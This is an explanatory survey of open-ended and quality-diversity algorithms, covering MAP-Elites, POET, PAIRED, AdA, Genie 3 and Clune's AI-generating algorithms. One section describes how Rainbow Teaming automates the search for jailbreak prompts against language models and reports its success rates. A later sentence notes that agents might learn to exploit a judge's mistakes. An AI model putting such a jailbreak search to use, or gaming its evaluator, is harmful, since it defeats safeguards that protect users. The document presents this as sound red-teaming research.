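| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg cut to half its length | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

In the four damaged conditions, recovery took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. The hand-designed gait is a weak comparison because it could not adapt. Cully and colleagues ran a better test by having a standard learning method search the 36 numbers directly, without the archive, and it found no gait that worked. They also got much the same results with six descriptors picked at random from a list of 63, so the results did not depend on a clever choice of descriptors.

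The archive held a fast gait for every pattern of leg use, including patterns slower than the best one on an intact robot. It therefore contained gaits that hardly used the leg the robot lost, although nobody had selected gaits for walking without it.

### Adversarial prompts

Researchers now apply the same method to language models. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) used MAP-Elites to search for adversarial prompts, inputs that get a model to produce harmful output its developers trained it to refuse. Their grid had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of risk and ten styles of attack.

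Each step used three language models. The algorithm picked a cell, favoring cells with weak prompts, and the first model rewrote a prompt stored in another cell to suit the chosen one. The second model, the target, answered the new prompt. The third compared this answer with the target's answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the algorithm kept the prompt that had drawn the more harmful answer.

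After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the stored prompts succeeded against small versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% succeeded against two other small models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. GPT-4 judged which prompts succeeded. In a check on 100 examples, it agreed with human judges 81% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83%).

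The stored prompts acted as stepping stones. A version that wrote every prompt from scratch had a lower success rate. In a separate test with trivia questions that the target answered wrongly, reusing stored questions raised coverage from 90% to 97%.

A full grid can still lack variety. Samvelyan and colleagues normally discarded new prompts that were too similar to their parents. When they removed this filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but a measure of overlap between the prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79, because the search reused the same effective wording in many cells. The descriptors classified these prompts as different although they were nearly the same.

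The researchers also trained Llama 2 further on the prompts to make it safer. Training on prompts from 12 archives reduced the success rate of prompts from three other archives from 92% to 0.3%. But when the researchers ran the whole search again on the retrained model, the new prompts succeeded 39% of the time. The 39% figure better indicates how the model would fare against an attacker who keeps looking for new weaknesses.

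### Programs that improve programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, evolves computer programs. A person supplies an initial program and an evaluator that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve shows stored programs to language models, which suggest changes, then runs the new versions and stores the ones that score well. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which uses the system to speed up calculations on encrypted data, lists MAP-Elites among the techniques AlphaEvolve can use to manage its stored programs.

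According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve's developers mention MAP-Elites as an inspiration but give no details. OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, can sort programs into a grid by their complexity and by how much they differ from the others, keeping the highest-scoring program in each cell. It also runs several populations, called islands, each with its own grid, and occasionally copies good programs from one to another. *RankEvolve* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to evolve algorithms that rank search results, measuring complexity by the length of the code. A 40-line program can then survive alongside a higher-scoring 400-line one, and may turn out to be easier to improve.

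AlphaEvolve has produced new mathematics. Its developers tested it on 54 sizes of matrix multiplication, looking for methods with fewer multiplications. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that it matched the best known result for 38 sizes and improved on it for 14. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Mathematicians later tried it on 67 problems. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) reports that it often matched the best known result and sometimes improved on it.

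*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (August 2026) concerns ω, a number that describes how fast the work of multiplying matrices must grow with their size. AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that took about five hours to calculate an upper limit on ω. The results improved when each new version of the program started from the best solution its parent had found. The researchers then checked the limit with exact fractions to rule out rounding errors.

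The grid's contribution to this success is harder to determine. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another open-source system and compares two kinds of MAP-Elites archive with a simple list of the highest-scoring programs. The system needed MAP-Elites to surpass AlphaEvolve's results in that experiment, and it did best with irregular cells instead of a square grid. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) is more cautious. It reports that OpenEvolve uses the grid only to choose additional programs to show the language model, while a separate rule picks the program to modify. Keeping a variety of programs probably helps on some problems, but these experiments don't show that MAP-Elites is the reason for AlphaEvolve's results.

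AlphaEvolve also uses variety for a different purpose than the quality-diversity algorithms do. Its users usually want one program with the highest possible score, and variety helps the search avoid getting stuck. The search for the damaged robot was meant to produce a variety of behaviors.

### When the grid is full

Once all nine cells in the earlier example contain a robot, every new robot lands in an occupied cell. The search can still find a faster tall, heavy robot, but it can't add a tenth kind. If no robot can go faster than 10, the QD-score can never exceed 90.

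*Quality Diversity* shows a search approaching such a limit. In its easiest maze, the four directions and five time periods gave 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. A robot that reached the goal earned 1,000 points, so the maximum QD-score was 1,024,000. The best methods consistently came close to it. Most runs of MAP-Elites with the direction descriptor scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000, but three scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. Those three runs also filled every cell, but mostly with robots that never escaped the first trap. A full grid can contain poor solutions, and the search may be unable to replace them.

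If qualities are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, every change to the archive adds at least 1 to the QD-score, so the archive can change at most 1,024,000 times. After that, it stays the same however long the program runs. A quality measure with no maximum would remove this limit, but the number of kinds would still be fixed.

Mouret and Clune drew the same conclusion in 2015, writing that MAP-Elites by definition cannot be open-ended because it cannot add kinds of cell that were missing from the original space. Samvelyan and colleagues nevertheless call Rainbow Teaming open-ended and cite Hughes and colleagues. An observer might keep finding the improved prompts both surprising and informative for some time, so the method could meet Hughes and colleagues' definition over a short horizon, but its archive still ends with at most 100 prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues did address another limit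 on progress. They had the judge compare pairs of answers because a score on a fixed scale can reach its maximum, after which the search can't recognize anything better.

A limited grid also makes it easier to decide when to stop. Mouret and Clune suggest ending a run when a chosen percentage of the cells is full, or when average quality reaches a chosen level. Novelty search has no comparable point at which it has covered everything. However, the designer sets the stopping rule for MAP-Elites, and the algorithm itself still maximizes quality within each cell.

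### Archives without a fixed grid

The simplest way to get more cells is to divide the existing ones. In one version, Mouret and Clune started with large cells and split them during the search. The smaller cells might distinguish seven heights instead of three, but the robots still vary only in height and weight, and only within the original ranges.

Other researchers have removed the grid. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) explains that an unstructured archive, which stores candidates by the distance between their descriptors, is useful when nobody knows the limits of the descriptor space in advance. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes the first paper's algorithm, also called Dominated Novelty Search, as a form of local competition that needs neither preset limits nor even a fixed minimum distance between candidates.

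*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) uses an archive whose cells can move to cover a wider range. The archive adds a cell for each new candidate until it reaches a maximum number. After that, if a new candidate is farther from its nearest cell than the two closest cells are from each other, one of those two cells moves to the candidate's position. Suppose the maximum is three, and the cells are at 0, 1 and 5 on a line. A candidate at 9 is 4 away from the nearest cell, while the closest pair is only 1 apart, so the cell at 0 or the cell at 1 moves to 9. The archive still has three cells and now covers a wider range, but it no longer separates candidates near 0 from those near 1.

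An archive with no size limit could grow forever if its descriptor were also unbounded, but growth alone would not make its contents interesting. For example, a robot in a maze without outer walls can always stop a little further away, and a program can always be one line longer.

The algorithm can also learn the descriptors itself. *AutoQD* (2025) aims to discover different behaviours automatically, and *Vector Quantized-Elites* presents a method meant to work without problem-specific descriptors. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) argues that fixed grids are unsuitable for learned descriptors, and uses distance-based archives instead. Learned descriptors can capture differences that the designer did not think of, but they don't necessarily remove the limit. *AutoQD* describes an archive with a finite number of cells, so the search can still fill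 it and run out of new kinds.

All of these methods improve how a search sorts its discoveries. In nature, the discoveries themselves create new niches, a process Soros and Stanley consider necessary for open-ended evolution. Mouret and Clune mention beavers, whose dams make ponds where other species can specialize. A program could imitate this by letting its environments change along with the agents that live in them.

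## How can environments and agents drive each other's development?

Coevolution occurs when two populations evolve together and each affects which members of the other survive. When foxes catch the slower rabbits, for example, the remaining rabbits are faster, so faster foxes are more likely to survive. Programmers have long used this principle to train game-playing programs against each other. The opponents improve but the game stays the same, so AlphaZero could play against itself for years without learning anything except Go, chess and shogi. Some open-endedness researchers therefore let the environments evolve too, so that the agents keep meeting new tasks.

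### Mazes and maze solvers

Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, evolved mazes alongside the neural networks that had to solve them. They wanted to produce variety without measuring it, as in nature, where an organism only has to survive long enough to reproduce. Their program therefore gave each population a minimal criterion that depended on the other. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could if at least one network solved it.

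Suppose the program starts with a one-turn maze that some of the networks can solve. The maze and those networks all reproduce, and a random change might give one copy of the maze a second turn. A maze with no way out never reproduces, because no network can solve it. But if any network solves the two-turn maze, that maze can reproduce too, and later networks can qualify to reproduce by solving either one.

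A single run produced a wide range of mazes and successful routes, and the mazes became more complex over time. The program didn't need an archive or a behaviour descriptor, whereas novelty search and MAP-Elites need both. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) cites the experiment as evidence that a designer doesn't have to write a descriptor or a fitness function. The designer still has to decide what a maze is and how it can change.

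With only these two rules, every network could qualify by solving the easiest maze. In a talk summarized by Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, Stanley explained that he prevented this by limiting how many networks could reproduce by solving any one maze. If the limit is five, a sixth network that solves the one-turn maze has to solve a different maze as well to reproduce. Stanley compared this to a habitat that has several scarce foods instead of one abundant food, so a species does better if it can eat more than one.

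The difficulty of the minimal criterion also matters. In *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) found that evolution stagnated completely when the criterion was extremely strict or not strict at all, and diverged in an orderly way between these extremes. Coevolution partly adjusts the difficulty by itself, since a harder maze survives only if some network can already solve it.

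That safeguard also slows progress. The program deletes any new maze that is slightly too hard for every current network, even if one of them could have learned to solve it with a little training. The mazes therefore become more complex only by drift, meaning random change that selection doesn't favour. The criterion is also only whether a network solves the maze, so a network that takes a long, clumsy route gains nothing by finding a better one.

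### How POET works

POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, is an algorithm that creates environments and trains agents to deal with them. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, developed it at Uber's AI laboratory to correct both weaknesses of the maze program. It keeps a list of pairs, each consisting of one environment and one agent. In their experiment, the environments were obstacle courses and the agents were networks that controlled a walking robot:

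1. The list starts with one pair, a flat course and a network with random weights.
2. In every iteration, POET trains each agent a little on its own course to raise its score there.
3. At regular intervals, it copies courses whose agents score at least 200 and randomly changes the obstacles in the copies. It can produce 512 new courses at a time.
4. It tests an agent on each new course, and rejects the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy).
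5. It gives priority to the most novel of the remaining courses and adds a limited number of them to the list.
6. If the list is full, the oldest pairs leave to make room.
7. At regular intervals, POET also tries transfer. It tests each agent on the other courses, both as it is and after one step of training there. If a visiting agent does better than a course's own agent, a copy of the visitor takes over.

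Wang and colleagues describe the fifth step somewhat inconsistently. In their general description, novelty takes priority, but in their account of the walking experiment, courses with lower scores enter first.

The filter in the fourth step is less strict than the one for mazes. An agent needs 230 points to solve a course. If it scores only 60, the maze program would have deleted the course, but POET keeps it because the agent has made a start and may improve. POET also keeps a new course that an agent solves immediately with a score of 250, since the agent could still walk faster or more efficiently. Although the filter is pass-or-fail, the training always favours a higher score, so a walker keeps improving after it has solved its course.

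POET trains its agents with evolution strategies, a method that makes many slightly different copies of a network and moves the network towards the copies that score well. Let θ be the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), E the score on the course, and ε₁ to εₙ a set of random changes. One step of training is then

θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) · Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ E(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ.

σ controls how much the copies differ from the original, and α controls the size of the step. Suppose a network has a single weight of 1, with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.01. One copy has a weight of 1.1 (ε = 1) and scores 12. The other has a weight of 0.9 (ε = −1) and scores 8. Multiplying each score by its ε and adding the results gives 12 − 8 = 4. Dividing by nσ = 0.2 gives 20, and multiplying by α gives 0.2, so the weight moves from 1 to 1.2. POET uses 512 copies per step and replaces their scores with ranks, which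 makes the steps less noisy. POET would also work with other training methods.

### Courses that direct training could not solve

The simulated robot has two legs and walks from left to right across two-dimensional ground. Its network receives 24 inputs, including ten distance readings, and controls four joints. Five parameters describe a course: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and surface roughness. The robot earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or using its motors heavily, and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

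Wang and colleagues first trained new networks directly on courses that POET had created and solved, using the same training method as POET. They made five attempts on each course, with up to 16,000 training steps per attempt.

| Course created and solved by POET | Best score in five direct attempts |
|---|---:|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rugged ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Steep stairs | 24.0 |
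| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 |

All of these scores are far below 230. The robots learned to walk up to an obstacle and stop, which earned a few points and avoided the penalty for falling. One stretched a foot down to the bottom of the first gap and kept its balance there until time ran out. Lehman and Stanley call this kind of problem deceptive, because a robot that tries to jump will usually fall at first, so the score leads the training away from the solution.

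In a more demanding comparison, the robot trained on a curriculum, a series of progressively harder courses that led from flat ground to the target. Each new course kept each obstacle as it was or made it one step larger, until the course matched the target. The robot moved on when it scored 200, the same score that lets a POET course reproduce. Wang and colleagues called a target challenging if it met one of three conditions, very challenging if it met two and extremely challenging if it met all three. The conditions were stumps at least 2.4 units high, gaps at least 6 units wide and a roughness of at least 4.5. The hardest standard version of the test has stumps up to 2 units high, gaps up to 3 units wide and a roughness of 1.

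The curriculum often worked on the challenging courses but consistently fell short on the two harder levels. The gap between the target and the closest course it could solve grew with each level. After creating a course, POET needed an average of 638 iterations to solve it if it was challenging, 1,180 if it was very challenging and 2,178 if it was extremely challenging.

The targets came from three runs of POET. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, or roughly 61,000 core-hours, which explains why there were only three. Wang and colleagues drew six targets from each run and attempted each target five times with the curriculum.

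The comparison favours POET because the targets were courses it had already solved, which guaranteed it a perfect record. The experiment that tried to evolve the Skull again favoured Picbreeder's users in the same way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an open-ended algorithm has no target in advance, so some analysis has to happen afterwards. They also admit that POET can't be guaranteed to reach any particular course. If someone had designed a difficult course beforehand, POET might never have produced anything like it.

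The training budgets were also less equal than they look. Each attempt with the curriculum received as much training as POET had used on the target and its direct ancestors, but none for the other branches POET had to explore to find the successful one. A full run of POET could involve 20 courses over 25,200 iterations, or about 500,000 steps of training in total. However, a full run solves many courses, and more training would probably not have helped robots that had learned to stand still.

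These experiments are therefore good evidence that some courses are very hard to learn directly but possible to learn by way of other courses. They are weaker evidence that POET is an efficient way to solve a problem someone has chosen.

### From kneeling to standing

In one run, the robot on the original flat course learned to shuffle forward in a kneeling posture. This worked well enough on flat ground, but it was a local optimum, so small changes to the movement didn't improve it.

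At iteration 400, POET copied the flat course and added small stumps. It started the new course with a copy of the kneeling robot, which could move forward but often tripped. Over several hundred iterations of training, the copy learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, POET tried it on the original flat course, where it did better than the kneeling robot and replaced it. Further training there gave it a faster walk that used less energy.

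To check what would have happened without the transfer, Wang and colleagues trained the kneeling robot on flat ground for 3,000 iterations and saw no substantial change. It finished with 309 points, compared with 349 for the standing robot after the same amount of training. The stumps had acted as a stepping stone to better walking on flat ground. A designer with that goal would have had little reason to add obstacles.

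In each of the three main runs, POET tested groups of visiting agents on courses about 19,000 times, and a visitor replaced the resident agent in 49% to 54% of these tests. These figures overstate how often the visitor was better, because scores vary by chance. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, concluded that many of the replacements were false positives. They required a visitor to beat the highest of the resident's five most recent scores, both before and after a step of training. The replacement rate fell to 22%, and POET solved equally difficult courses with about 20% less training.

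A better test of transfer between courses is to switch it off, as the researchers did in three more runs of POET in 2019. These runs covered much less of the range of possible courses and solved no extremely challenging ones. Transfer was therefore essential in this experiment, even if many individual transfers achieved nothing.

### How Enhanced POET delayed stagnation

After about 20,000 iterations, the original POET had almost stopped producing new courses that it could solve. Its five obstacle parameters had upper limits, so the program could in principle reach the highest stumps and the widest gaps. The robot's body was also fixed, and no amount of training would let it jump a gap too wide for its legs.

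Enhanced POET, the 2020 version of POET, describes the ground with a network that takes a horizontal position and returns the ground's height there. Picbreeder draws its images with the same kind of network. In principle, such networks can describe any landscape at any level of detail. Enhanced POET's courses had slopes, pits and jagged surfaces in shapes that nobody had listed in advance.

The new courses required a new measure of novelty. The original POET compared courses by their obstacle parameters, but there was no obvious way to compare two arbitrary landscapes. Wang and colleagues compared them by the order in which agents rank on them. Their measure works as follows:

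1. Each course tests every agent on the current list and in the archive of earlier pairs.
2. The program limits very high and very low scores, because differences between complete failures, or between agents that have mastered the course, are not informative.
3. It replaces the scores with ranks, spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5.
4. The distance between two courses is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between their lists of ranks. The novelty of a course is its average distance from its five nearest neighbours.

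Suppose three agents are ranked on flat ground, with A first, B second and C last because it wastes energy by walking with one leg raised. If 0.5 is the top rank, the list for flat ground is (0.5, 0, −0.5). A gently sloping course may produce the same order, which puts it at distance 0 from flat ground. On a course with high stumps, the raised leg is an advantage and the order reverses to (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The distance from flat ground is then √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41, so the stumps count as a new kind of challenge.

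Researchers could apply this measure to almost any environment in which agents receive scores, because it isn't defined in terms of stumps, slopes or legs. But its results depend on which agents exist. If a course is harder for every agent but leaves their ranking unchanged, it counts as no different from the easier one. A course that requires an entirely new skill might also not count as new until some agent begins to learn that skill. On the original type of course, the general measure needed about 82% more training than the hand-designed one to reach the same variety and difficulty.

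Wang and colleagues also proposed measuring progress by the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts towards the total if it was neither too easy nor too hard for all the agents produced up to that point, and if some agent eventually solves it. If the total keeps rising, the program is still producing tasks that are new to its agents and possible to learn. The measure is based on the agents' performance, so it doesn't show whether a person would still find the courses interesting.

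The original POET and Enhanced POET had similar totals at first. The original's total levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while Enhanced POET's kept rising almost linearly until the experiment ended at 60,000, slowing slightly after 30,000. These results come from five runs of each version. A 60,000-iteration run of Enhanced POET took about 12 days on 750 cores.

The comparison changed the landscapes, the novelty measure and the transfer rule together. Wang and colleagues attribute the longer run mainly to the landscapes, which offered more possibilities, and say that the other changes made it practical to explore them. This is plausible, because when they tested each of the other two changes on the original obstacles, the courses were about as difficult as before. If they are right, the most important improvement was a richer set of tasks, which a person had to design.

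The slowdown after 30,000 iterations occurred because the courses had become harder and agents needed more training before a course could reproduce, not because there were no new courses. But Wang and colleagues expected the total to level off eventually, because this robot can physically cross only so many landscapes. They argued that this limit comes from the domain and that the algorithm itself has none. Stanley later made the same point in his 2021 talk, saying that however varied his mazes became, they would still be mazes.

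Enhanced POET also passed a more careful version of the test against direct training. The researchers took the course with the lowest initial score from near the beginning, the middle and near the end of each of five runs, which gave 15 difficult targets. They then trained agents on these targets with and without a curriculum that gradually raised the landscape from flat ground to its full height. These attempts solved some of the early courses but did much worse than POET on the later ones. The selection rule makes this test more convincing than the 2019 one, although POET had again already solved every target.

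There is evidence that POET does more than wander almost at random through possible courses. Wang and colleagues cite the useful skills its robots learned, such as walking efficiently and bracing for a landing after a long fall. The failed attempts at direct training are stronger evidence, since a random series of easy courses would not have produced tasks that the other methods couldn't solve.

### Agents that run out of capacity

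The agents can also limit an open-ended process. In *Enhanced POET*, every robot had a network of the same size, with two layers of 40 units between its inputs and outputs. In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) suspected that such a network would eventually be too small for the courses. They let the networks grow by using NEAT, the algorithm that Lehman and Stanley had combined with novelty search.

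With fixed networks, the number of new courses solved rose more slowly after about 13,000 iterations. Smaller fixed networks, with two layers of 20 units, did much worse from the start. The best version with growing networks kept solving new courses at a steady rate. Its agents also did better on courses from the other versions, leaving only 10% unsolved.

However, Nasir and colleagues did only two runs of each version, because each run took between 50,000 and 200,000 core-hours. They also kept 20 active courses instead of 40, so their figure of 13,000 iterations can't be compared directly with the slowdown reported in 2020. And they trained with NEAT, which tested many more candidate networks than evolution strategies did, so the steady rate might have come from the extra search or the new method, and not only from growth. The comparison between the two fixed sizes is simpler and does suggest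 that capacity matters. Nasir and colleagues think a larger fixed network would only postpone the slowdown.

Their survey lists several other uses of POET, including three-dimensional walking, evolving robot bodies and generating levels for two-dimensional video games. These show that the method works outside the original obstacle courses. In each of these projects, a person still chooses the type of environment at the start.

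### Environments chosen by regret

POET's limits of 50 and 300 only make sense for the walking robot's scoring system, so a designer would have to choose new ones for another task. PAIRED, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead chooses environments by regret, the difference between the best score an agent could have achieved and the score it did achieve.

Since the best possible score is usually unknown, PAIRED estimates it with a second agent. The first agent, the protagonist, is the one that the designer wants to train. The second, the antagonist, tries the same environments. A third program, the adversary, creates the environments and learns to make this difference as large as possible:

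estimated regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score.

| Course | Protagonist's score | Antagonist's score | Estimated regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flat ground | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Low stumps | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| A wall too high to climb | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary rewarded for regret builds stumps that the antagonist can cross but the protagonist can't yet, whereas one rewarded only for the protagonist's failure would build an impassable wall. As the protagonist learns to handle stumps, the regret falls and the adversary has to find another obstacle. This produces a curriculum without fixed limits on difficulty.

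The antagonist's skill limits the accuracy of the estimate. If a course is possible but neither agent has learned to cross it, the estimated regret is 0, the same as for the wall. The adversary therefore has no incentive to offer that course, even if it would be a useful stepping stone.

ACCEL, a later method by Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues, makes small changes to existing environments and keeps the ones with high estimated regret. Complexity builds up through these edits, much as it does in POET. The main difference is that POET trains a specialist for each course, while PAIRED and ACCEL aim to train one agent that can handle a wide range of environments. A generalist is more useful if nobody knows which environment it will face, but POET's separate agents make it easier to preserve an unusual skill, such as walking with one leg raised, until a course appears where it is useful.

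### XLand and AdA

DeepMind tried to train general agents on a much larger scale in XLand, a collection of simulated 3D games. According to Nasir and colleagues, a single agent trained on 700,000 games, some of them multiplayer, and could then play some new games without practicing them first.

AdA, its successor, trained in a second version of XLand with 25 billion possible tasks, each combining the layout of a world with the rules of a game. Training prioritized the tasks from which the agent could learn the most, which serves the same purpose as POET's filter. Hughes and colleagues report that AdA gradually learned to handle a wider range of unfamiliar tasks, some immediately and others after a few attempts. They consider it open-ended to an observer trying to predict what the agent will be able to do next. The order of the tasks helps the observer see how one skill prepares the agent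 for another.

AdA's novelty levels off after about a month, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's network. Researchers found the same limits in the walking experiments, where the landscapes had limited variety and the networks were fixed.

The plateau occurs because the number of tasks is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. An agent attempting a different task every second would need almost 800 years to get through all 25 billion, but many combinations of a layout and a set of rules require the same skills. Similarly, a robot that can cross a gap of 5 units learns little from one of 4.9. Once the agent has mastered the skills that the tasks share, most of the remaining tasks are no longer surprising.

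### Generated worlds in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to remove the limit on variety by generating whole worlds. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind introduced in August 2025, is a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change in response to an agent's actions. A user describes a place in words, and Genie 3 generates it at 24 frames per second as a person or an agent moves around in it. Nobody has to program the landscape or choose a list of obstacles. The user can also change the world while it runs, for example by altering the weather or adding an animal.

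DeepMind tested these worlds with SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in video games. The researchers gave SIMA goals, such as walking to a particular object, and Genie 3 generated the scenes that resulted from SIMA's actions. In November 2025, the company reported that SIMA 2 could also improve by practicing in generated worlds. Gemini, Google's language model, proposed tasks and estimated how well the agent had done.

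This is closer to POET than Genie 3 alone is, because the program supplies both a world and a task. But POET's courses change in response to what its agents can do, and a skill from one course can spread to another over thousands of iterations. A world model generates only what somebody asks for, so a researcher who wanted the same effect would have to add a difficulty filter, a measure of novelty and a way to transfer agents.

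Generated worlds also make it harder to measure an agent's success. The walking robot's simulator calculates exactly how far the robot has moved and whether it has fallen. Genie 3 produces images, so a person or another model has to judge from them whether the agent succeeded. An agent might then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes or errors in the world's physics. At its launch, Genie 3 could keep a world consistent for only a few minutes, allowed agents a limited range of actions and had difficulty with several agents in the same world. Those limits rule out the long interactions between species that make natural environments productive.

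Other recent work has used simple tasks and studied how solutions spread between them. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) describes a population that starts as random computer code. Programs that copied themselves emerged reliably, as did programs that solved arithmetic problems. The researchers divided the population into niches with different tasks and allowed a little exchange between niches. Solutions to the simpler tasks then became stepping stones to the harder ones, although the researchers had not arranged the tasks in a series.

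This resembles transfer in POET, but it occurred among programs that also had to evolve the ability to reproduce. The result suggests that transfer between tasks can be useful well beyond walking robots. The researchers chose all the tasks, so it doesn't show that such a system can invent its own. Each task was to calculate a polynomial, such as x² + 3x, on a simulated processor with no multiplication instruction.

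## Why expect open-ended search to produce general intelligence?

POET's robots learned only to cross rough ground, but Jeff Clune, one of POET's developers, thinks that algorithms of this kind could lead to general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter. His 2019 paper *AI-GAs* proposed building an AI-generating algorithm, one that learns by itself how to produce general AI. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues went further and argued that any superhuman intelligence has to be open-ended.

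People who connect open-endedness with general intelligence may mean that open-endedness is enough to produce it, necessary for it, or only the fastest route to it. The evidence differs for each claim.

### Building intelligence piece by piece

Clune contrasts his proposal with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers discover the parts an intelligent machine needs and then put them together. He lists dozens of candidate parts, including attention (a way for a network to pick out the relevant pieces of its input), external memory, planning algorithms and methods of exploration. Most machine learning papers introduce or refine one such part. Nobody knows how many are still missing, or which version of each is right.

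Clune expects assembling the parts to be even harder. A part may work well with some parts and badly with others, and engineers would have to debug a machine made of many interacting networks that they don't fully understand. If the machine needs 50 parts and each comes in three versions, there are 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, ways to choose the versions, before anyone decides how to connect them. The most ambitious combinations he mentioned had around six to thirteen parts. He thinks the whole job might take a very large team many years, like the Apollo programme, whereas researchers usually earn credit by publishing a few papers a year in small teams.

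An AI-generating algorithm would learn most of the parts that an intelligent machine needs. A designer might still supply the basic types of artificial neuron, the populations of agents and the rules for moving agents between environments. Clune hypothesizes that an AI-generating algorithm needs fewer hand-made parts than an intelligent machine does, and that people will find those parts more easily.

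### The three pillars

Clune divides the work into three "pillars": learned architectures, learned learning algorithms and generated environments.

A neural network's architecture is its layout, including the number of layers and how they connect. In architecture search, a program tries many layouts and keeps those that perform well after training. By 2019, such programs had found networks that beat the best human designs on CIFAR and ImageNet, two image-recognition tests that specialists had already spent years working on.

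Learning a learning algorithm is known as meta-learning. One well-known method, MAML, keeps an ordinary learning rule and looks for initial weights from which a network can quickly learn any of several tasks. Let θ be the initial weights, Lᵢ the error on task i and α the size of a learning step. After one step on task i, the weights are

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ),

where ∇Lᵢ(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest. MAML looks for the θ that makes Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′) as small as possible, so it minimizes the error after learning and not before.

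Suppose a network has a single weight, whose best value is 2 for one task and 4 for another. The error is the squared distance from the best value, and the step size α is 0.25, so one step halves the distance. If the weight starts at 2, the error after a step is 0 on the first task and 1 on the second, a total of 1. If it starts at 3, the weight moves to 2.5 or 3.5, depending on the task. The error is then 0.25 on each, a total of 0.5, so 3 is the better starting point.

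Another approach trains a network with internal memory on many tasks until its activity alone can carry out learning, with its weights fixed. Clune compares this to evolution, a slow and wasteful process that produced brains able to learn from a few examples. He accepts that an AI-generating algorithm would also be wasteful during development, but thinks the waste would be worthwhile if the resulting AI could, for example, learn to recognize a new disease from very few cases.

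Clune considers generating environments the least understood pillar and probably the hardest. Nobody knows which environments would produce general intelligence, or in what order an agent should encounter them.

Clune thinks designers can't produce general AI by choosing a target, such as a high score on an IQ test, and searching for environments that help an agent reach it, though he thinks this method can work for modest goals. He borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman, in which someone tries to breed intelligence by giving IQ tests to bacteria. All the bacteria fail, so the experimenter can't use the test to choose which of them to keep.

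Clune prefers an open-ended process that keeps generating new environments and agents that can deal with them. He expects general AI to emerge eventually as the solution to one or more of these environments. The designer would not have to define intelligence in advance, because Clune thinks we would recognize it when we saw it.

POET was a first step, but it could vary only a few kinds of obstacle. Clune wants a way to describe every possible environment, a property he calls "Darwin Complete". A neural network that generates environments or training data might have this property in principle. His group trained such a network to produce images that taught a second network to read handwritten digits. The second network learned four times faster from these images than from real digits, although the images were unrecognizable to people. This experiment had a fixed target, so it shows that a network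 can generate useful training data but not that it can keep inventing worthwhile tasks.

For that, the generator needs a reward, and Clune did not know what it should be. His best suggestion was to reward an environment that meets two conditions:

1. Agents from earlier environments learn to perform well in it faster than agents that start from scratch. This rules out arbitrary challenges that have nothing in common with the others.
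2. The environment is neither too easy nor too hard, so the agents make progress as they practise.

An environment would pass if a new agent needed 1,000 attempts to master it and an experienced one needed 400. But a long series of musical exercises could meet both conditions and still produce an agent that knows only music. Clune also suggested rewarding agents that handle many different environments. He did not expect any of his ideas to work without much more research.

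### Clune's case for the approach

Clune thought his approach was more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, but he was highly uncertain. He thought even a 1% to 5% chance of coming first would justify a corresponding share of research funding. He based his case mainly on the history of machine learning, growth in computing power and evolution.

The historical argument is that learned parts tend to replace designed ones. In computer vision, programmers first tried to write the whole system by hand. They then designed detectors for features such as edges and textures, and a learning algorithm determined how to use them. From about 2012, neural networks learned the features too, and performed better. Clune expects learned architectures, learning algorithms and environments to replace designed ones as well.

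The trend in vision is real, but it has not yet gone as far as Clune's pillars require. For example, researchers at Google designed the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, by hand in 2017. The trend also doesn't show when learned methods might overtake manual design. Clune himself expected the manual approach to produce the better systems in the near to middle term.

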